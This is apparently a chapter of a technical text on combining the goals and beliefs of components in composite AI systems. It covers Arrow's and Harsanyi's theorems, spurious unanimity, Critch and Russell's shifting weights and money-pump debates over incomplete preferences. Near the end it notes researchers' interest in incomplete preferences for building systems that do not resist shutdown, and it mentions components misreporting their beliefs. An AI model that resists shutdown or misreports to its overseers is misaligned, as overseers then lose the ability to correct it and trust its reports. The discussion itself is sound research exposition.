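In the examples so far, the company supplied the utilities and the models disagreed only about the facts. Many composites have no single owner to supply the utilities. For example, two departments may share a system that signs contracts for them, with one agent representing each department. If the agents have different goals, the system has to combine those goals as well as the agents' probabilities.

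### Majority cycles

The simplest way to report a goal is to rank the options. When the release committee's three models did this earlier, majority voting produced a cycle, in which every option loses to one of the others by two votes to one. The committee can still reach a decision by voting on one pair and then putting the winner against the remaining option, but the result depends on which pair comes first:

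| First vote | Winner | Final vote | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| full release or trial | full release | full release or hold back | hold back |
| trial or hold back | trial | trial or full release | full release |
| hold back or full release | hold back | hold back or trial | trial |

Whoever sets the agenda can therefore get any of the three decisions, and an outsider can exploit the cycle with a money pump.

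If three models each rank three options without ties, there are 6³ = 216 possible combinations of rankings, and 12 of them produce a cycle. If every combination were equally likely, a cycle would occur 5.6% of the time, rising to about 9% in a very large committee. Real rankings usually have more structure. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that an odd number of voters can't produce a cycle if the options lie on a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from that voter's favourite, in either direction. The committee's options do lie on a line, from cautious to bold, but Model 3 produces the cycle by ranking the two extremes above the trial in the middle. If it ranked the trial second, the trial would beat both other options.

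### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow asked whether some other way of combining rankings could do better than majority voting. Arrow's theorem, published in 1951 and later revised, applies to two or more voters and three or more options. It considers rules that meet four conditions:

- Any input. The rule gives a result for every combination of rankings.
- A ranking as output. The group's preferences are complete and transitive, though they may include ties.
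- Unanimity. If every voter prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Independence. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.

The only rules that meet all four are dictatorships, under which the group prefers one option to another whenever one particular voter does.

The proof is short if the rule must also treat all voters alike and all options alike. With three voters, a two-to-one vote between two options must then always have the same effect. If the majority's choice wins, the committee's rankings produce a cycle, and if the minority's choice wins, they produce the reverse cycle. Otherwise, every two-to-one vote counts as a tie. Suppose the voters rank three options as a, b, c; as b, a, c; and as a, c, b. They split two to one on a against b and on b against c, so a ties with b and b ties with c. Transitivity then requires a to tie with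 c, which violates unanimity because every voter prefers a to c.

Arrow proved that dropping the requirement to treat voters equally admits only dictatorships. For three voters and three options, there are 6²¹⁶ (about 10¹⁶⁸) possible rules that always return a ranking without ties. Only three of them meet Arrow's conditions, one for each voter as dictator.

Most voting rules in use violate independence. Under the Borda count, an option gets two points for each first place and one for each second place. Suppose Models 1 and 2 rank the options as full release, trial, hold back, and Model 3 ranks them as trial, full release, hold back. The full release wins by five points to four. If Model 3 moves holding back from third place to second, the full release and the trial tie at four points, and the trial wins if the committee breaks ties in favour of caution. The winner then changes even though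 no model has changed how it ranks the trial against the full release.

Model 3 could also make this change dishonestly. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if a rule picks a single winner and at least three options can win, the rule is either a dictatorship or open to manipulation. A rule is open to manipulation if, in some situation, a voter can get a result it prefers by misreporting its ranking. The theorem does not apply to a majority vote between two options, so a builder can avoid the problem by reducing a decision to two options, though the choice of those two then matters as much as the vote.

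### Harsanyi's theorem

Rankings don't show how strongly each voter prefers one option to another. Model 1 would give the same ranking whether it rated a trial almost as good as a full release or hardly better than holding back. Utilities include this information, and the economist John Harsanyi used them to obtain a much more encouraging result in 1955.

Harsanyi's theorem concerns lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. It assumes that each component ranks lotteries by expected utility and that the composite does too. It also assumes a form of unanimity: if every component is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the composite. The composite's utility must then be a weighted sum of the components' utilities, apart from a constant that affects no decision:

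U = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ

The proof first shows that the composite's evaluation of a lottery depends only on the list of the components' expected utilities, because the composite must be indifferent between two lotteries that give every component the same expected utility. The composite also ranks lotteries by expected utility, so a half-and-half mixture of two lotteries must have a value halfway between theirs. The only functions of the list with this property for all such mixtures are weighted sums plus a constant.

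With unanimity in this form, the theorem allows negative weights, and a composite that gave a component negative weight would work against it. Dietrich (2021) explains in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that stronger versions of the condition rule this out. If the composite must also find one lottery at least as good as another whenever every component does, no weight is negative. If it must strictly prefer one lottery whenever at least one component does and no component prefers the other, every weight is positive.

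The theorem doesn't say what the weights should be. A component's choices reveal its utilities only up to a change of scale, so multiplying all of them by 5 describes exactly the same preferences. It can still change the composite's decision:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Sum | Sum with Agent 2's utilities multiplied by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Trial | 6 | 8 | 14 | 46 |
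| Hold back | 0 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

Agent 2's choices could not show which column of sums is right. Deciding that requires comparing one unit of Agent 1's utility with one unit of Agent 2's, and the theorem gives no way to do this.

A common solution is to rescale each agent's utilities so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) credits a derivation of this rule to Brandl in 2021. In the table, the rule selects the trial, which totals 1.4 against 1 for each of the other options. But adding an option that nobody wants can change the result. Suppose someone adds deleting the software, which has utility −90 for Agent 1 and 0 for Agent 2. Agent 1's three original options now score 1, 0.96 and 0.90, because they are far better than deletion. The totals become 1.00 for a full release, 1.76 for a trial and 1.90 for holding back, so the composite holds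 the software back. Whoever writes the list of options can therefore change how much influence each agent has.

The weights don't have to be fair either. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, notes that a system that serves one party and ignores the other is still efficient, since nobody can improve it for the neglected party without making it worse for the favoured one. Critch adds that a party will also compare the system with the best it could get without an agreement, and a weighted sum can leave that party worse off than it would be without one.

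The builder can settle by principle how weights behave when teams merge. If two separate teams both prefer one option to another, the merged team should prefer it too. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi show that, with sufficiently varied preferences, this requirement means the components' relative weights stay fixed when teams merge, just as their condition on merged beliefs did. The values of those weights have to come from outside the theory, for example from a contract between the departments.

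Harsanyi took the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism, the moral view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Critics reply that a utility function of this kind describes choices between lotteries and may not measure well-being. A builder who only needs a consistent rule for combining goals does not need to settle this dispute.

### When the components also disagree about the facts

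Harsanyi's lotteries have known probabilities, so the components can't disagree about the odds. The theorem fails when they do.

Suppose two departments each have an agent in the shared system, and the system can enter a deal that depends on whether a large customer renews its contract this year. Call renewal S. If S occurs, Department 2 pays 12 units, with 10 going to Department 1 and 2 to a broker. If S doesn't occur, Department 1 pays 12 and Department 2 receives 10. Agent 1 puts the probability of S at 0.8, and Agent 2 puts it at 0.2.

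| | If S occurs | If S does not occur | Expected by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department 1 | +10 | −12 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = +5.6 |
| Department 2 | −12 | +10 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = +5.6 |
| Equally weighted sum | −2 | −2 | |

Both agents want the deal, so unanimity requires the system to accept it. But a system that maximises the equally weighted sum of their utilities must refuse, whatever probability it assigns to S, because the deal lowers that sum by 2 whether or not S holds.

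Other weights can make the system accept this particular deal, but no choice of weights and probabilities respects unanimity in every case. Suppose the system assigns its own probability q to S, and consider deals that affect only Department 1, which gains x if S occurs and loses y otherwise. Agent 2 is indifferent to these deals, so under the stronger form of unanimity the system must follow Agent 1, who accepts when 0.8x > 0.2y. The system accepts when qx > (1 − q)y, since its weight on Department 1 multiplies both sides and cancels. These conditions are equivalent for every x and y only if q = 0.8. By the same argument, deals that affect only Department 2 require q = 0.2, so no system can respect unanimity for both kinds of deal.

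Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that only a dictatorial rule for combining beliefs meets four conditions. The group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities, and its utilities only on the members' utilities. The group adopts any probabilities on which all members agree, and its decisions are Pareto efficient for the members.

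Letting the members' goals influence the group's beliefs does not avoid the problem, as Mongin (1995) showed in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*. Mongin took one fixed set of members and asked whether any coherent group preferences, however formed, respect the members' unanimous choices. Apart from special cases in which some members' probabilities or utilities are combinations of the others', only dictatorships satisfy the weaker form of unanimity, meaning that the group copies one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. No group preferences satisfy the stronger form unless the members have identical probabilities or identical utilities, as Mongin (1993) explains in an earlier version of the paper.

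Even if the agents disagree only slightly, putting S at 0.50 and 0.51, the argument above still requires q to equal two different numbers. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2026) extends this result to members who consider many probabilities possible but some more plausible than others. In that setting, the group must ignore someone's preferences unless at least one probability distribution is among the most plausible for every member.

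But a small disagreement has little practical effect. If the agents assign S probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, each expects to lose about 0.8 on the deal, so both refuse it. They would still bet 10 units against each other, but only if the broker took less than about 0.4. The conflict between unanimity and coherence matters most in a system whose components disagree widely about both facts and goals.

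### Spurious unanimity

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin also argued that the group shouldn't respect every unanimous preference. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), he imagines a poor country that could build a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some citizens want to replace the old way of life and think the bridge will bring enough trade to do it. The others treasure the old way of life and think the bridge will bring only a little convenience. All of them want the bridge, but at least one group is wrong about what it will do. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, because the citizens agree on the choice but not on the reasons for it.

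Mongin argues that whoever decides for the group needs a reason to prefer one option, and that people's preference for it isn't itself a reason. The reasons have to come from the members' probabilities and utilities. When these conflict, they don't support any particular decision. So spurious unanimity gives the group no reason to build the bridge or to leave it unbuilt.

Such cases are easy to construct. Mongin shows that if two members assign different probabilities to events that can be divided as finely as one likes, and they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, there is always a choice on which they agree for opposite reasons. The components could even agree on their own aggregation rule for opposite reasons. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), some voters favour an amendment and others oppose it, and each side believes that more than two thirds of voters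 share its view. Both sides therefore support a two-thirds rule, each expecting to win.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, connect the argument to trade. A trade based on different tastes can benefit both sides, since tastes can't be mistaken, but when a trade is based on incompatible beliefs, at least one side may be making a mistake. They would therefore count a unanimous preference only if some single belief could justify it for everyone. The deal over S fails this test, because Department 1 gains on average only if the probability of S is above 0.545, and Department 2 only if it is below 0.455. If the loser lost only 1 unit instead of 12, the deal would pass, since at a probability of 0.5 each department would expect to gain 4.5.

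A system that has only its components' choices can't apply such a test, because it needs their probabilities and utilities separately and can't reliably infer these from choices. An agent that accepts a bet on S may think S is likely, or it may value money more when S occurs. A builder who wants to detect spurious unanimity should therefore have each component report its probabilities and utilities in separate fields.

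### Counting unanimity only when beliefs are shared

A group can be coherent without ignoring anyone if it doesn't have to follow every unanimous preference. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, apply the unanimity condition only to options whose outcome probabilities all members agree on. They assume that the members and the group maximise expected utility, and that events can be divided finely. They prove that the group then meets this condition exactly when its utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its probability is a weighted sum of their probabilities. The weighted sum of probabilities is a linear pool if its weights aren't negative.

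A composite can weight its components' beliefs differently from their utilities. It can give one component's beliefs a large weight and its utilities a small one, which suits a technical specialist that advises on a decision for others.

With equal weights, this composite puts S at 0.5 and refuses the deal over the customer's contract. It therefore doesn't always do what its components all want. Gilboa and colleagues illustrate the point with two gentlemen who both want to fight a duel because each is at least 85% sure of winning. They claim only that the men's agreement can't justify the duel, not that the duel must not take place.

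The linear pool also has the updating problem that appeared when the release committee combined probabilities, and Dietrich shows that it can reverse a decision. In Dietrich's version of the duel, one man has utility 1 for winning and −5 for losing, and the other has 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Calling off the duel has utility 0 for both. The second man may have a better weapon, in which case he will win, and then both men learn that he doesn't have one. The table gives the group's expected utility for the duel, with equal weights throughout:

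| Rule for beliefs | Before the news | After, if the men update first | After, if the group updates its own probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | −0.75 | −0.19 | +0.08 |
| Logarithmic pool | −0.74 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

A group that used the linear pool might plan to allow the duel if the weapons turned out to be equal, then learn that they were equal, pool the men's updated beliefs and abandon the plan. Dietrich proves that if there are at least three possible states of the world, only one kind of rule updates consistently, responds continuously to the members' preferences and respects unanimous indifference when the members share all their beliefs. This kind of rule takes a weighted sum of the utilities and a logarithmic pool of the probabilities. Its unanimity condition is even weaker than the previous one, because it doesn't apply when members agree on the probabilities that matter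 for a choice but disagree about others.

Dietrich considers that an advantage, because members can share a belief for incompatible reasons. Mongin gives an example of a shared belief that the group should reject. In an urn, 1% of the balls are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private, put it back, and report how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Suppose both report 1%. Someone who had drawn a black ball would have reported 99%, so both must have drawn white balls, and the total is certainly even. All three pools would still give a probability of 1% or less.

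The two can fix this by exchanging their reports, after which both will see what happened. *Bayesian social aggregation* raises the same objection to Gilboa and colleagues' condition, which can force the group to follow a preference that every member would drop after sharing what they know. It argues that anyone who knows the members' beliefs well enough to apply the condition could have pooled the members' private information instead.

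### Suspending judgment

A composite can also avoid settling on one probability. Its preferences are then incomplete, so some pairs of options are unranked rather than equally good. In the standard model, an agent keeps a set of probabilities and prefers one option to another only if the first does better under all of them.

Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014) studied groups whose members have such preferences. Unanimity no longer requires everyone to hold the same beliefs. The group can give weight to every member as long as at least one probability distribution is plausible to all of them. If Agent 1 thought the probability of S was between 0.4 and 0.8, and Agent 2 thought it was between 0.2 and 0.6, the system could respect both by using only probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6. If they instead held single probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, there would be no overlap, and the impossibility result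 would apply again.

Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, add that a member's refusal to rank two options is also information. They consider a second kind of unanimity, which requires that if no member finds one option at least as good as another, the group should not either. This requirement fails even when the members have the same set of beliefs.

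In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which has utility 0 for both. The reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70 in one state of the world, and Ann −70 and Bob 30 in the other. Both consider any probability from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible for the first state. At 0.8, Ann expects 10 from the reform, so she can't conclude that the status quo is at least as good. Bob can't either, because he expects 10 at 0.2. Under the new condition, the group therefore can't conclude that the status quo is at least as good. But if the group weights their utilities equally, the reform's total is −40 in both states, so the group must prefer the status quo. Ann and Bob agree only because each relies on a different probability from the set they share.

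Kurata and Nakamura prove that the condition forces the group to follow one member's goals, unless all the members whose goals count have the same single probability. They then limit the condition to options on which the members' tastes agree. This weaker condition allows weighted sums of everyone's utilities, but it restricts how the group may narrow its beliefs. Whichever plausible probability we take from each member, the group must keep at least one weighted average of those probabilities.

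Suppose Ann and Bob would each get 30 from the reform in the first state and −70 in the second. Ann thinks the first state has a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and Bob between 0.2 and 0.3. The reform is worth having only if the probability is at least 0.7, so neither can recommend it. A group that kept only Ann's 0.8 would recommend it. The condition rules this out because it requires the group to also keep some probability between 0.3 and 0.6.

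Members may also be unsure about their goals. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) give each member a set of utility functions instead of a set of probabilities. When the odds are known, the second kind of unanimity no longer leads to a dictatorship. It requires the group to keep a weighted sum for every combination of the members' utility functions.

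A system that suspends judgment still doesn't prefer the deal between the two departments. With equal weights, the deal loses 2 whatever the probability of S, so the system refuses it. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the weighted sum is +1.2 if S occurs and −3.2 if it doesn't. The expected value is +0.32 if the probability of S is 0.8 and −2.32 if it is 0.2. A system that keeps both probabilities therefore has no preference and needs a default, like a committee with a high voting threshold.

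### Letting the weights shift

The remaining response is to keep unanimity and give up the fixed weights. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) starts from the interests of parties who could each build their own system instead of sharing one. If a shared system refuses deals that both parties want, they have less reason to share it. Critch is particularly concerned about countries that might otherwise race to build powerful AI.

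In their example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each has utility 30 for the whole cake, 20 for half and 0 for none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets a utility of 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second plan, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

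A plan is efficient for a system's members if no other plan is better for one of them without being worse for another. Critch and Russell prove that a plan is efficient only if the system follows two rules. It must use each member's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that member. It must also multiply each member's weight by the probability that the member's beliefs assigned to what the system has observed.

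For the two departments, suppose the weights start at 0.5 each and S occurs. Agent 1 gave S a probability of 0.8 and Agent 2 gave it 0.2, so the products are

0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10

Dividing by their sum gives new weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The system accepts the deal at the start because each agent expects +5.6 by its own beliefs. It has no reason to cancel the deal once S has occurred, because the deal is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = +5.6 at the new weights. If the weights had stayed at one half, the deal would be worth −1.

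The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, and the proof uses this. An imaginary coin toss, with the starting weights as its odds, decides which of two worlds is real. In one, Agent 1's beliefs are correct and only Department 1's utility counts. In the other, the same holds for Agent 2 and Department 2. An efficient plan is what a single agent would choose if it didn't know how the coin had landed, and the shifting weights are that agent's changing estimate of the result. When the members have the same beliefs, no observation favours either world, so the weights stay fixed and Harsanyi's theorem follows as a special case.

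In the release committee's example, a similar adjustment of weights made averaged probabilities consistent with Bayes' rule, but it changed only the models' influence on the committee's beliefs. Here, a good forecaster also gains control over the goals. Small differences in the members' forecasts add up quickly. If two members start with equal weights, and one gives probability 0.6 to each of ten observations while the other gives 0.4, their weights become 98% and 2%.

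Critch lists several obstacles to using the method. The method assumes that the members know one another's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob knows something that Alice doesn't, Alice should first learn from him, and might even accept a lower weight in exchange for the information. A member may also gain by misreporting its beliefs or utilities. Critch and Russell note that the agreement is attractive only if the loser will still honour it after the bets are settled.

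The charge of spurious unanimity also applies in full. The two departments together lose 2 units on every such deal, and the broker collects them. Whether that is acceptable depends on whom the system serves. The three models on the release committee all advise one company, which bears the total loss, so their agreement is not in itself a reason to act. The company should combine their probabilities and apply its own utilities. Shifting weights make more sense for separate parties who could leave the system and accept the risk of being wrong.

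### Why such a composite does not look like one agent

Someone who watched the cake robot without knowing its history would find it hard to identify its goals. Critch and Russell check every fixed pair of weights. If Alice's weight is below one third, the robot always gives the cake to Bob. Between one third and two thirds it splits the cake, and above two thirds it gives the cake to Alice. At exactly one third or two thirds, it may choose either of the two neighboring options. No fixed weights give both Alice and Bob the 27 they each expect from the bet.

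The observer could instead say that the robot's goal is to give red cakes to Alice and green cakes to Bob. This fits the behaviour, but neither Alice nor Bob has such a goal, and it doesn't help predict what the robot will do next. If the robot later plans their weekend, it will still count Alice's wishes nine times as heavily as Bob's after a red cake, so the colour of the cake will affect the choice between the beach and the mountains.

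The only single agent that fits all of this behaviour is the imaginary one that is unsure how the coin landed. That agent treats evidence about the world as evidence about which goal is correct. Critch suggests that a person who worked this way might experience a shift in the weights as learning the answer to a moral question. To predict the robot's behaviour, an observer would need the starting weights, both sets of utilities and the probabilities that Alice and Bob gave to everything the robot has seen.

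An assessor who infers a composite's goals from a month of its decisions may therefore predict the next month's decisions badly, even if nothing has gone wrong. With a log of each component's forecasts from the start, the assessor could calculate how far the weights should have moved and notice if the system's priorities have changed by more than that.

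## Testing whether a composite can be exploited

An assessor can test whether a composite will trade its way into a loss by offering it trades and counting what it has at the end. The release committee has already failed the simplest version of this test. Its majority preferences run in a circle, so an outsider who offered holding back, then a trial, then a full release collected $3 and left it with its original plan. But if the outsider had offered a trial first, the committee would have refused, since a majority prefers the full release, and a careless assessor might have concluded that nothing was wrong.

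### Giving notice of the offers

Suppose the assessor announces all three offers before making the first. The committee then stops after the first swap, like the professor with the job contracts, because it foresees that going on to a trial would end in a full release, and a majority prefers holding back to a full release. It has paid $1 for a plan it prefers to its original one.

Foresight doesn't help against the Upfront Money Pump in *Money-Pump Arguments*, where the payment comes first. The committee starts with a full release, and the offers end as soon as it accepts one.

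| Offer | Result if it accepts | Result it foresees if it refuses | Models in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $1 to stop the offers | full release, $1 poorer | trial | 1 and 3 |
| 2. Switch to a trial | trial | hold back | 1 and 2 |
| 3. Switch to holding back | hold back | full release | 2 and 3 |

The committee works from the bottom row up and pays $1 at the first offer, although it could keep the full release for free by refusing all three. Gustafsson shows that adding earlier rounds can raise the loss above $1 million if small sums never change the preferences.

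A loss with full notice is better evidence that the committee's preferences are at fault than a loss without notice, which may show only that the outsider knew more than the committee did.

### Veto committees

Suppose the company now lets the committee change its plan only if all three models prefer the new one. A composite with this rule is called a veto committee. Here, every possible change has at least one opponent, so the committee keeps its current plan and the outsider collects nothing. Any veto committee accepts only trades that are an improvement for every component, so no sequence of accepted trades can return it to its starting point with less money.

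The drawback of this protection is that the committee's preferences are incomplete. It won't swap a trial for a full release or the reverse, but it doesn't regard the two as equally good. If it did, adding $1 to either plan would make it prefer that plan. With a veto, the extra $1 changes nothing as long as some model's preference against the swap outweighs it.

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, once concluded from such cases that a system can be impossible to exploit even if it doesn't maximise a utility function. He also argued that unexploitable preferences over a finite list of options always match those of some veto committee. Each member of the committee has a complete ranking of the options, and the system prefers one option to another exactly when every member does. Complete preferences can be described with a single member, while more complicated gaps in the preferences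 require more members.

### Markets

A market resembles a veto committee, because no trader has to accept a deal that makes it worse off. For example, a market might have two agents that trade computing time and storage. Agent 1's utility is 2 ln(c) + ln(s) and Agent 2's is ln(c) + 2 ln(s), where c and s are the units of computing time and storage the agent holds. Together they hold 10,000 units of each good, and an outsider offers them 5,000 units of computing time for 3,000 units of storage.

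If Agent 1 owns nearly everything, the deal changes its utility by 2 ln(1.5) + ln(0.7) ≈ +0.45, and the market accepts. If Agent 2 owns nearly everything, the deal changes its utility by ln(1.5) + 2 ln(0.7) ≈ −0.31, and the market refuses. The market's total holdings are the same in both cases, so no utility function of those totals can explain both decisions. In economists' terms, the market has no representative agent. Its response depends on which agent has become rich, which an outsider may be unable to see.

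Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that looking at totals is wrong because a market could have preferences about who owns what. Wentworth answered that such a market would still pass up sure gains. Suppose one offer takes one unit of computing time from Agent 1 and gives Agent 2 two units of storage. Another gives Agent 1 three units of computing time and takes two units of storage from Agent 2. Agent 1 refuses the first offer and Agent 2 refuses the second, because each would lose resources. Accepting both would have given Agent 1 two more units of computing time and left Agent 2 with the same amount of storage.

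Soares replied that capable agents would accept both offers, after which Agent 1 would give Agent 2 one of the extra units. They could also cooperate without side payments. For example, if a coin toss decides which of two agents gains $1,000,000 while the other loses $1, both expect to gain by agreeing beforehand to accept either result. Dividing such gains requires some shared idea of a fair split, because the agents' utilities have no common scale.

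A system can avoid sure losses and still fail to take sure gains, though people often treat these two properties as one. In the exchange, Soares granted that many existing systems have only the first property, but he expected very capable AI systems to have both.

### The contract argument

Soares's objection persuaded Wentworth, who set out a version of it with David Lorell. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, imagine that they have to share a pizza and value the toppings as follows:

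| Utility for | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

John and David get three offers to swap their current pizza for a random one, and they swap only if both prefer the new one. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. No utility function that treats unranked options as equal fits this behaviour. It would have to give mushroom the same value as anchovy, and anchovy the same value as pepperoni, but both people prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

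John and David can sign a contract before the offers begin. John gives up his veto on changes from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on changes from anchovy to pepperoni. This gives them a complete shared ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. But David could end up worse off if chances to leave anchovy are much more common than chances to reach it. So under the contract each of them gives up his veto only with a certain probability, and they choose the probabilities so that anchovy remains exactly as likely as before.

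Suppose John and David start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings. The contract then balances if John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability 7/9, decided by a single random draw at the start.

| Final pizza | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| Pepperoni | 23.2% | 28.0% |
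| Anchovy | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Sausage | 48.8% | 48.8% |

The only effect is to turn some mushroom pizzas into pepperoni pizzas, which both of them want.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that the same trick works whenever a system prefers B to A and cannot rank a third option, C, against either. If no such trio exists, a utility function can already represent the preferences. They conclude that a group with vetoes has an incentive to become a single utility maximiser, and that a system that keeps its preferences incomplete follows a dominated strategy, meaning that another available plan would lead to a result it prefers.

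They present this as a sketch and list several weak points. David and John have to agree about how likely each offer is, or they may find no probabilities that suit both. The pair also think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If many vegetarians were offering sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, a pair that planned ahead would accept a mushroom pizza to trade it for a sausage one. The contract would then have to account for each pizza's value in later trades, which changes as the remaining offers run out.

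### The Caprice Rule

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that the contract repairs a defect in the veto rule, and that incomplete preferences don't require that rule. Thornley's argument uses two tests. In both, the system starts with option A and is offered a swap for B, which it cannot rank against A. If it accepts, it can then swap B for A−, a slightly worse version of A, in one test, or for A+, a slightly better version, in the other. In the pizza example, A is mushroom, B is anchovy and A+ is pepperoni.

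| Rule | Second offer is A− | Second offer is A+ |
|---|---|---|
| Swap only for something preferred (veto) | keeps A: passes | keeps A: fails |
| Choose freely between unranked options | may end with A−: fails | may keep A: fails |
| Caprice Rule | ends with A or B: passes | ends with A+ or B: passes |

The Caprice Rule compares whole sequences of trades. It excludes a sequence if another available one ends in a result that is at least as good by every component's utility function and better by at least one. The system may choose arbitrarily among the remaining sequences. In the first test, it may swap A for B but will not then accept A−, because it could have kept A. In the second, it will not keep A, because it could get A+.

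The rule never makes the system choose against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming. The system gives up A only if at least one of the results that can follow is no worse than A. Suppose those results are B and C, and B is worse than A, so the rule requires C. If C were worse than B, it would also be worse than A. Both results would then be worse than A, and the system would not have given up A.

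A system that follows the rule still has incomplete preferences, and an assessor can see this in its behaviour. It may swap A for B, swap B back for A, and then decline a slightly improved B. A utility maximiser that made the first two swaps would have to value A and B equally, so it would accept the improved B.

### Does the system know which trades are coming?

Wentworth objected that real systems seldom know what they will be offered later. When David and John consider trading a mushroom pizza for an anchovy one, they don't know whether anyone will later offer them pepperoni.

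Thornley's answer was to apply the rule to gambles. Suppose a system serves two departments. Department 1's weight could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest going to Department 2, and the system prefers an option only if it is better across that whole range. Option A gives Department 2 a benefit of 10, A+ gives it 11, and B gives Department 1 a benefit of 10. If the system swaps A for B, there is a 50% chance that it will then be offered A+, and it expects to accept that offer 20% of the time. The swap is therefore a gamble with a 10% chance of A+ and a 90% chance of B.

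| | Value if Department 1's weight is 0.4 | Value if it is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep A | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| Gamble | 4.26 | 5.84 |

Neither is better at both weights, so keeping A is not a dominated strategy.

Thornley showed that a general rule meant to prevent missed gains can create cyclic preferences, which a money pump exploits. The rule favours any plan whose result might be better than what the system has and can't be worse. Under this rule, the system should still plan to swap for B and then take A+ if it can, because the result will be either better than A or unranked against it, however the chance event turns out. But the system would also prefer B to a coin toss between B− and A+, because B beats B− and is unranked against A+. By the same reasoning, it would prefer that coin toss to A, A to a coin toss between A− and B+, and that second coin toss to B.

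Thornley also questioned where the pressure to complete the preferences would come from. A system that knows about A+ can avoid missing it by following the Caprice Rule, while one that doesn't know about A+ never notices the loss and so has no reason to change. The pressure would have to come from a designer or training process that accounts for later offers that the system doesn't foresee. Even then, completing the preferences helps only if some offers are more likely than others. If A+ and B+ are equally likely to become available, and A+ can be reached only from B and B+ only from A, a system that keeps A with probability p misses out with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is.

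A committee whose components vote on each offer separately will miss gains like those in the pizza example, which gives its owner a reason to rewrite its rules. If the components compare whole plans instead, the committee can keep the gaps in its preferences without following a dominated strategy. Some researchers want to use such gaps to build systems that don't resist shutdown, which is one reason the dispute has attracted so much attention.

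### Formal results

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proved versions of Thornley's claims. Petersen distinguishes a forcing money pump, in which the agent's preferences compel each losing step, from a non-forcing one, in which they only allow it. An agent is unexploitable if no forcing pump works on it, opportunistic if no non-forcing pump does, and invulnerable if it is both.

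Without uncertainty, even an agent that never looks ahead is unexploitable if no cycle in its preferences contains a strict preference. This condition, called Suzumura consistency, is weaker than transitivity. Opportunism needs a better choice rule. Petersen starts from one that Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Bradley's rule removes every option that is worse than another, then every option the agent considers exactly as good as a removed one. Petersen's version, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this rule to plans and also requires that no other surviving plan strictly dominated the chosen plan at an earlier point.

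An agent that follows the rule and reasons backwards from its later choices is invulnerable, even under uncertainty and when the chance of an event depends on what the agent plans to do after it. Bradley's original rule does not guarantee this. The results cover decision problems of any finite size, which partly answers Wentworth's complaint that the examples were too small to be realistic. The results assume that the agent has a single probability for each event, so they don't directly cover a composite that also suspends judgment about the facts.

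Such an agent might still fill its gaps one decision at a time until it behaved like a utility maximiser. Petersen compares it to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have chosen the water. The proofs limit how far this process can go for agents that don't know which decisions lie ahead. Such an agent fills no gaps unless new options appear, and even then the number of mutually unranked options permanently limits how far the process can go. Critics reply that the agent has made all its commitments at the start. The rule also gives an agent no reason to protect its gaps if someone offers to fill them.

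### What a money-pump argument assumes

Writers on AI safety have often appealed to "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent must maximise expected utility or else follow a dominated strategy. Thornley examined the theorems usually cited and found that none proves this. The best known derives expected utility from completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, but it doesn't concern losses. Dutch book theorems concern losses but apply only to probabilities. The complete class theorem, which concerns dominated strategies, assumes complete and transitive preferences.

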